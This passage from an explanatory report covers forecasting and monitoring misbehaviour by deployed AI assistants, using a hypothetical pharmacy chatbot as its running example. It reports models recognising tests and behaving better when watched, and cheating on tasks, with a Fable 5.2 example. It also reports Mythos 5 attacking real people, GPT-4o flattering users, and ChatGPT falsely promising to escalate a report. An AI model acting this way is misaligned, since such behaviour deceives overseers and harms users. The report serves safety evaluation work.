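|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
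| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For a release decision, whether a rate rises or falls may matter more than its exact value. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test.

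These percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, pooled over three releases. The methods differed in only five cases, three about extremism and two about help with violent wrongdoing. Every model had a perfect score on the existing test's extremism prompts, so that test could not predict any change. Tests that models already pass have this weakness, but five cases in two categories are limited evidence that the other method is better in general.

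Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is this high mostly because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

In a direct test the researchers had planned, the simulation did not outperform the simple assumption that rates would stay the same. Its forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A pharmacy would most want to know about these behaviours, but it cannot tell in advance which ones they are.

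The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

The researchers looked for the cause of such errors by having GPT-5.4 generate new replies in its own past conversations, which should reproduce the actual rate of each behaviour. The rates did not match for the behaviours with the largest errors, so the test setup must have differed from the product. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the mismatch came from the software that generated the replies, which it has since fixed.

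The pharmacy should run the same check before trusting a forecast. It can replay its current model on its logs and see whether known mistakes, such as failing to ask for the tablet strength, occur as often as they did with customers.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The earlier figure of 300,000 clean conversations for claim B holds only if the test matches real use exactly. To allow for a fivefold error, the pharmacy would need to show a rate below 1 in 500,000, which takes 1.5 million clean conversations.

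### What a replay leaves out

In each replayed conversation, the new model writes one reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tends to give way when a customer keeps asking for a higher dose, replaying conversations in which the old model held firm may never show the gradual decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates of average rates, but a few very long conversations would hardly affect those averages.

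The grading also covers only that one reply, whereas claim B covers the whole conversation. If conversations have five replies on average, a failure in 1 in 100,000 conversations can mean that only 1 in 500,000 replies fails. The pharmacy would have to replay every reply in each sampled conversation, or sample about five times as many conversations.

Customers also change how they use an assistant when its abilities change. If the new model can read photographs of tablets, customers will start sending such photographs, and the old conversations will contain few examples. The GPT-5 results are weak evidence about such a change, because successive GPT-5 models are similar products.

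The rate at which a model shows a behaviour can drift even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, rates varied more between weeks within one release than between one release and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Recent conversations therefore probably give better forecasts than a large archive.

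OpenAI's sample left out business customers, developers who use the model through its programming interface, users who do not let the company train on their data, temporary chats, and any conversation with an attached file. A pharmacy that buys the model through the programming interface therefore gets no forecast for its customers. If it applied similar rules to its own logs, it would exclude every conversation in which a customer attached a photo of a prescription.

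A replay also needs something to answer the new model's tool calls, because a test must not place real orders. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to some services. Another model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this information. The pharmacy could give the imitating model a read-only copy of its prescription records as they stood on the day of each conversation.

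New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Even then, they could miss a kind that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 conversations (0.003%). That is nearly three times claim B's limit, so a new kind of dangerous advice could make the claim false without anyone noticing. The assumption also has little support. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour.

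Finally, the forecast and the rate used to check it both depend on the same graders. If the graders miss half of all dangerous replies, both rates come out at half their true value and the forecast appears correct. The pharmacy therefore has to measure its graders' errors separately.

### How models recognise tests

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on this and two other measures of test awareness.

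Smaller models are worse at telling test transcripts from real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 500 chat transcripts to 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people.

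Some of the models had recognised only the format. When the researchers used prompts that mixed the two clues, such as real requests laid out like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 62%, and several models that had seemed good at spotting tests dropped to about chance. A pharmacy can remove the format clue by writing test messages the way customers write them.

In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI Security Institute tried to make simulated coding sessions as realistic as possible. They took tasks from their colleagues' real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had a language model play the user and the tools. They then showed three Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than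 guessing.

The same simulator was much less convincing when the task was unusual. In these scenarios, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models could tell these sessions from real ones, often because the situation was sensitive.

The pharmacy's test would contain both kinds of clue. A patient called "Test Patient", born on 1 January 1970, reveals the test, but realistic records can fix that. A customer who opens by asking for a lethal dose suggests a test however realistic the records are. This need not distort the result if such requests are as common in real use as in the test, because the model would then be equally likely to treat real conversations as tests. It matters if the test contains far more of them than real use does.

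Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. In the sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes newer tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The scenarios may not be comparable, so these figures do not measure a trend. But testers can no longer assume that a leading model will believe a scenario is real.

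### Noticing a test and acting on it

Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned that they might be in a test, carried out the task anyway, and later reasoned as if the situation were real. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the case study, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Such counts don't show whether the model behaved differently as a result.

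Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of real ones. If the differential (the test rate minus the real rate) is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases, and the claim is false even though the test supported it.

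They also prove that an average score over both settings cannot reveal the differential. Over an equal mix of tests and real conversations, a model that misbehaves half the time in each setting averages 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves in every real conversation and never in a test. An evaluator therefore has to measure the two settings separately, but anyone who already knows the rate in use has little need for the test. The pharmacy could measure the differential for its current assistant, but it would have to assume that the next model behaves similarly.

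The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning.

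A simpler experiment gave a similar result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the effect is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

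Anthropic has its own evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had a judge review signs of internal activity in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

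A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. Nayan and colleagues added short notes to 200 harmful requests and gave them to 35 models. A note that a grader would assess the reply reduced average compliance from 18% to 13%, and a note that the situation was real reduced it to 12%. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that test results overstate safety. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, so a model that treats a test as make-believe may behave worse in it.

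In a similar case, during a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

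Newer models did better, but nobody has established why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would lead to good behaviour in the test, so the test results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

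The pharmacy could run its own version of peralice's experiment by giving the assistant the same customer questions with and without a line stating that this is a test, then counting a common mistake such as a missing warning. If the line reduces the mistakes, signs of testing affect the assistant's behaviour, and the pharmacy should distrust its clean test results. If the line changes nothing, the assistant may behave the same way in tests and in use, or it may have detected the test without the line. Replayed conversations make the second explanation less likely.

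### What outsiders can do without the logs

A regulator or independent researcher usually has no access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. For each of three GPT-5 models, the team replaced the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with one generated by that model.

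The forecasts were less accurate, wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. For behaviours such as deception, the average error was higher when the grader could not see the model's reasoning (a factor of 3.1, compared with 2.5), but this difference could be due to chance.

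WildChat's conversations came from earlier versions of ChatGPT, so they may be unusually well suited to testing it. They represent a pharmacy's customers much less well. An outsider could select the conversations about medicines, but would find few, and none would include a prescription record.

Public conversations can also help check whether a test is realistic. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection measured how often its model Beam mentioned a test during safety evaluations and during replayed WildChat conversations. The rates were similar, except in evaluations that used jailbreaks, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting one. Reflection notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates are only mildly reassuring.

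An evaluator with no suitable conversations has to simulate customers, and the Brazilian bank Nubank has checked how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the bank and the company that makes the simulator, compared 1,000 real and 250 simulated support chats for each of four versions of an assistant. Failure scores from the real and simulated chats had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

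The simulated customers wrote far too much. In 89% of real chats, the customer typed 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated chats. This could hide failures in a pharmacy's tests, because a talkative simulated patient may mention the tablet strength, the kidney disease and the other medicines, while a real one types "how many can i take". If the operator publishes basic statistics about its chats, an evaluator can use them to correct the length of the simulated chats, but not to infer which facts customers leave out.

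Nubank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try on real customers, and two live trials showed improvements. Choosing between versions requires less accuracy than estimating a failure rate, because a simulator can rank two versions correctly even if it gets both failure rates wrong, as long as its errors are similar for both.

A regulator with legal powers could do better by sending its grading software to the pharmacy, having it replay a random sample of conversations there, and receiving only the counts. Customers' messages would then stay with the pharmacy. The regulator would still have to check that the sample was random and that the pharmacy had not removed awkward conversations first. It could, for example, choose the conversation numbers itself and compare the total number of conversations with billing records.

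## Monitoring conversations after release

Monitoring after release examines the questions customers actually ask. However, the pharmacy's staff cannot read a million conversations a month, and the harm from a wrong dose occurs after the customer has closed the chat.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, divide monitoring into six categories. The pharmacy could ask a question under each:

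| Category | A question for the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still give correct doses? |
| Operational | Can it always reach the prescription records? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the replies correctly? |
| Security | Is anyone trying to order another person's medicines? |
| Compliance | Does every refill order follow pharmacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do customers use their medicines more safely than before? |

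Claim B falls mainly under functionality. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lack reliable labels for functionality, because finding out whether a live output was correct is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible. The pharmacy can see immediately from its order log whether a refill went out without a valid prescription, but no log records whether a dose was dangerous. It has to find that out from classifiers, random audits, user reports, incident databases or studies of what happened to patients.

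### Almost every flag is a false alarm

Suppose an automatic classifier reads every conversation, catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. In a month with ten failures, the most that claim B tolerates on average, it raises about 1,008 flags:

- dangerous conversations flagged: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- safe conversations flagged: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

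Now suppose a bad update raises the number of failures to 50. The classifier catches 40 of them, and the total rises to about 1,040 flags. The monthly number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a manager who watches only the total would not notice the increase. Failures would have to rise about ninefold to push the total two standard deviations above normal.

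A change in customers' questions can also hide a rise in failures or look like one. If flu season brings more questions about children's doses and the false-alarm rate goes from 0.10% to 0.11%, the classifier raises 100 extra flags, three times as many as the fivefold increase in failures added.

Reading every flag removes most of this noise. The table assumes that a pharmacist needs two minutes per conversation and judges each one correctly:

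| Method | Month with 10 failures | Month with 50 failures | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the flags | About 1,008 flags | About 1,040 flags | None |
| Read every flagged conversation | 8 failures found | 40 failures found | 34 hours |
| Read 10,000 random conversations | 10% chance of finding any | 39% chance of finding any | 333 hours |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for reviewing logged conversations. When limited to flagging at most 5% of safe items, it caught 93.2% of harmful replies, and the next best model caught 65.7%. For the pharmacy's conversations, a 5% limit would allow 50,000 false alarms a month. Reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours reading them to find nine failures. A stricter threshold would reduce the reading but miss more failures. Some models offer little choice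 of threshold, because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1.

Flags for rare categories can be far less accurate. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to flag users' hostile messages to chatbots, and a language model then checked a sample of the flags. Only 1.3% of the hate-speech flags were correct. Quotations, fiction and requests for translation counted as false alarms because the user was not attacking the assistant.

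Classifiers also detect only the problems they were built to detect. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI was already searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations before it began looking for signs of self-harm or distress.

### Random audits find what classifiers miss

If a new model starts making a mistake the classifier does not detect, the number of confirmed failures stays at eight, however carefully pharmacists review the flagged conversations. A random audit can find such a mistake, but only if it is fairly common. If failures occur at claim B's limit, an audit of 10,000 conversations will probably find none, and that result puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000, 30 times the limit.

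In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier with a random audit to check Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards. The model that talks with the user can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier shows a banner with such resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm.

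The researchers drew 20,000 real conversations at random and ran another language model, the judge, four times on each. Psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had missed, and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of these, the chat model had still offered crisis resources. In the other three, which concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, the classifier had missed the risk and the chat model had not offered crisis resources.

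The paper reports this as 3 failures among 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. Without those, the rate is 0.56%.

To look for cases that the judge had missed, psychologists also read 600 random conversations without seeing which ones it had flagged. Six contained a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and the chat model had offered crisis resources in each. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain an unhandled risk. For people in crisis, the failure rate among conversations that contain a risk matters more, and zero failures in six is compatible with a rate as high as 39%.

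Reviewers' limited time also forced the study to raise its threshold for human review. In September 2025, a conversation went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in any of its four runs. This produced more false alarms than they could keep reading, so from December a conversation needed three flags. The September data support the change, since all three failures had at least three flags.

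Small samples are just as weak at detecting a change between versions. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compared an old and a new version of an assistant on the same traffic, using classifiers for risks such as false promises and wrong advice about refunds. It found no statistically reliable increase in these risks, and describes the result as monitoring evidence, not proof that the versions are equally safe. The comparison used 2,318 of the new version's responses. If a failure went from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no examples of it about four times out of five.

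### What users and databases report

Customers can report failures that no classifier recognises, but few will. Participants in NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and the answers to come mainly from unhappy users. A customer who is given a dangerous dose in a friendly, confident reply has no reason to be unhappy until they discover the error. In one of the three failures that the psychologists found in Ash, the user had praised the chatbot for easing an urge to self-harm. The praise may well have been deserved, but it gave no sign that the safeguard had failed.

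Some customers will try to report a problem in the chat itself. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the conversations of Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had spent nearly a month convincing Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and asked to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised several times to escalate the conversation internally for review. The pharmacy should therefore put a report button outside the conversation and have ordinary software issue a receipt, so that customers never have to rely on the model to confirm that their report was received.

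Incident databases collect reports about many products, so they are useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test, but they are a poor guide to how often failures occur. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that many countries require companies to report harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but no comparable duty exists for chatbots. Most people have never heard of the voluntary databases, so incidents are reported very unevenly. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that news coverage heavily influences which incidents get recorded, and each database also applies its own criteria.

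*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to use incident reports to measure how often chatbots encourage suicide, or fail to discourage it, when talking with suicidal users. Most of the matching reports concerned physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, and others described how chatbots tend to respond. A conversation in which a chatbot encouraged suicide but the user did not act on it would rarely be reported.

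The databases also don't record how many people used a chatbot safely. The same paper cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. The number of reports could therefore double in a year even if no chatbot became more dangerous.

### Harm that never appears in the transcript

A customer may thank the assistant for its advice, then take too much acetaminophen because of it and go to hospital. The transcript would not show this harm, so researchers could find it only by studying patients.

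Reiter knows of few studies that monitor conversations with real patients. In one trial, 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while a physician watched each session, ready to stop it. The physicians stopped none, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected minor errors. This kind of monitoring can prevent harm, but it needs a physician for every conversation. The sample is also small: 100 sessions without a stop are compatible with up to 3% of sessions needing one.

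Health records cover far more people. Reiter describes a study of psychiatric notes covering 1.5 million people in Denmark, which found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use, such as stronger delusions or mania. These cases made up less than 0.1% of the service's patients. But the notes mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up and the clinician wrote it down, so the study probably missed cases. The percentage also includes patients who never used a chatbot, so it does not measure the risk to those who did.

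The pharmacy could compare its conversations with hospital records, if the law and its customers allowed it. Suppose an average of 100 customers go to hospital each month because of their medicines, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If the assistant caused ten more admissions, the increase would be hard to distinguish from normal monthly variation, since it would be only about one standard deviation. The flags have the same problem. Investigators would have to read these patients' conversations to find out which admissions were related to the assistant's advice.

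### An update that OpenAI withdrew after a weekend

Monitoring can catch a failure quickly when it is common and easy to see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the model's sycophancy clear. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a very large number of them within a few days.

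Tests before release had not prevented this. OpenAI's fixed tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, this training makes a model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

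Dangerous dosing advice would be much harder to notice over a weekend. If the pharmacy's failure rate rose fivefold on a Friday, then by Sunday night, after 100,000 conversations, about five customers would have received dangerous advice instead of the usual one. None of the five could see the others' replies, and most would not know that their own was wrong.

### Estimating mental-health emergencies

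In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental-health problems. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's audience of more than 800 million a week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
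| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The estimates are very sensitive to false alarms. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged only 0.02% of all users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, 160,000 of the 560,000 people it counted would have been included by mistake. The company warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve, but it does not say how often its flags are correct.

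These figures are also estimates of how many users may be in distress, not of how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in real use by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem. The company does not give the rates before or after the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people still receive an undesired response. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI cautions that such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

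Even experts often disagree about what a good response is. When clinicians judged whether responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Pharmacists would probably agree more often about whether a dose exceeds the maximum, but they may disagree as often as the clinicians did about whether a missing warning was dangerous.

ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.5 million people a week. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the share has changed, because neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, nor its next update, in May, gave new estimates.

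More is known about how models respond in simulations than in real conversations. Transluce, an independent evaluator, tested 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. In August 2026, Transluce reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises, but sometimes still respond poorly to creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

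### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Reviewing replies one at a time can miss a danger that comes from their combination. Suppose a customer asks for the maximum dose of acetaminophen, and the assistant replies that an adult can take two 500 mg tablets four times a day. Five turns later the customer asks for something for a blocked nose at night, and the assistant suggests a cold remedy that contains another 650 mg. Either reply could be acceptable on its own, but a customer who follows both would take 4,650 mg a day, above the usual limit of 4,000 mg.

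Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a study from July, call this conversational risk accumulation. By their definition, the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn looks low-risk when judged alone, and a program that remembers earlier turns could detect the problem. They compute three signals after each turn:

- **Drift:** how far the topic has moved from the user's first request, measured by comparing embeddings.
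- **Accumulation:** how much sensitive information the model has revealed about each person or organisation. The score rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- **Falling resistance:** whether the model refuses less often than it did a few turns earlier.

The simplest version adds these up with fixed weights, after scaling:

risk score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × falling resistance

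The researchers tested it on generated conversations of eight user turns each, half unsafe and half safe, on matching topics. It scored a random unsafe conversation higher than a random safe one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the largest drift score from any single turn ranked the unsafe conversation higher 55% of the time. CRA-Net, a small neural network trained to combine the signals and a few other features over time, did so 99% of the time. With its threshold set to catch about 90% of unsafe conversations, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the safe ones.

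CRA-Net also did well on attacks written by people. After training only on generated conversations, it ranked an unsafe conversation above a safe one 92% of the time. This may somewhat overstate how well it detects unsafe conversations, because those came from a collection of attacks, while the safe ones came from chats shared by ordinary users. A detector could partly succeed by recognising the difference in style.

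Unfamiliar kinds of attack were much harder to detect. When Mishra and colleagues trained a variant of CRA-Net on four families of attack and tested it on a fifth, it ranked the conversations correctly only about 65% of the time. When they trained it on two families, it did worse than guessing.

Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety model that read the whole transcript, was nearly perfect on both the generated conversations and the human-written attacks. Reading the whole conversation therefore seems to matter more than these signals. CRA-Net's advantage is that it needs little enough computation to give a new score after every turn, so it could trigger a warning before the conversation ends.

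Neither would necessarily help with the cold remedy, because the accumulation signal tracks facts about people and organisations rather than drug doses, and the customer's requests never drift far from medicines. An ordinary program that adds up the active ingredients in everything the assistant has recommended would work better for the pharmacy. False alarms would also remain a problem for the general method, because CRA-Net's recommended setting allows it to flag up to 1% of ordinary conversations, or up to 10,000 a month at the pharmacy.

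Risk can also build up across separate conversations, for example if the customer asks about the cold remedy two days later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The company does not give the starting rates, so the improvement for suicide and self-harm could be from 40% to 56% or from 60% to 83%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes that could affect a later conversation.

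### What privacy rules out

Having people read flagged conversations is the best remedy for false alarms, but also the most intrusive. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect psychological risks in chatbot conversations, recommends against routine human review of users' chats. It suggests testing its classifier on synthetic conversations and outside datasets instead, and applying it only to the assistant's replies.

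Both suggestions have drawbacks. The paper warns that a classifier's probabilities may not stay accurate when it moves from test data to real traffic, and an operator who never reads real flags may not notice. A reply can also be impossible to judge on its own, because the tablet strength may appear only in the customer's messages.

Rao and colleagues cite work showing that the times and details in an incident report can be enough to identify a user even after names are removed. They also describe legal obstacles to sharing logs. The company that built the pharmacy's model may know about a fault that other customers have had, and the pharmacy knows what its patients asked, but privacy commitments can prevent them from combining this information.

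Asking users for consent protects them but changes who is studied. Stamatis and colleagues could study only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and those who decline may be more distressed or less trusting. Privacy can also limit how a company responds when monitoring correctly flags a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

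### How many failures come before the alarm

Monitoring detects most failures only after they have reached a customer. Better methods can reduce the number of customers who encounter a failure before it is detected, but not to zero.

Suppose the pharmacy reads all its flags every week and investigates if it confirms six or more failures. At the failure rate that claim B allows, the classifier would catch about two failures a week, and chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one week in 80. If failures rose fivefold, there would be a 90% chance of triggering an investigation at the end of the first full week. By then, about 12 customers would have received dangerous advice. Lowering the threshold to four would catch smaller rises, but chance alone would then trigger an investigation about once every eight weeks.

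These figures assume that reviewers keep up with the transcripts and recognise dangerous doses in them. If the pharmacy waited for complaints or hospital records instead, weeks or months could pass before anyone connected an injury to a conversation. When the alarm goes off, some customers who received the advice may not yet have acted on it, so the pharmacy should contact them before looking for the cause.

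Releasing an update to a few customers first does not reduce the number of failures that occur before the pharmacy confirms six. If the classifier catches 80% of failures, that takes seven or eight on average, whether they occur among all customers in a few days or among 5% of them over several months. A gradual release does limit the harm that continues while reviewers read the flags and engineers restore the old version. It also protects most customers if the update is so bad that failures appear within hours.

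## Combining the evidence into one argument

The pharmacy now has a proof about its ordering software, a large test that found no failures, a report from its security specialists and a monitoring plan. A regulator who receives these as separate documents cannot easily see which result supports which claim, or how many claims would lose support if one result were wrong.

Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writers divide the main claim into sub-claims, each resting on evidence and assumptions, and list the doubts they could not remove. According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the consultancy Adelard, a British defence standard of 1997 was the first to explicitly require a safety case for software. The standard's key features included proof, statistical testing and "multi-legged" arguments,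 in which different kinds of evidence support the same claim.

### The pharmacy's safety case

The top claim is that release 4.2 is safe enough to answer customers' questions about medicines and order their refills.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A holds | Proof about the ordering software; 160 hours of hostile testing | Every order passes the check; the login and the prescription records are right | The specialists missed one of three planted flaws and had no staff accounts |
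| Claim B holds for the test population | 375,000 test conversations with no failure found | The grader catches 80% of dangerous replies | The grader may miss kinds of error that were absent from its calibration |
| The test resembles real use | Replaying the current assistant on its logs reproduces its known error rates | Next month's customers resemble last month's | Replays reveal little about very long conversations |
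| The pharmacy will notice if it is wrong | Staged release; pharmacists read every flagged conversation | The classifier keeps working and the reviewers keep up | Some customers receive bad advice before anyone notices |

The 375,000 conversations are equivalent to 300,000 with a perfect grader.

Even if all four sub-claims are true, the top claim does not follow, because the assistant could cause a harm that none of them covers. It could, for example, reveal one patient's prescriptions to another. The pharmacy therefore needs a fifth sub-claim, that its list of harms leaves out nothing serious. This is the hardest to support, because the evidence is mostly that several well-informed people looked for other harms and found none.

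### Doubt that more testing cannot remove

Suppose the tests support claim B with probability 99.9% if they are representative of real use, and there is a 95% chance that they are. If they are not representative, they are no evidence about real customers, and a cautious regulator has to allow for claim B being false. The guaranteed support is then:

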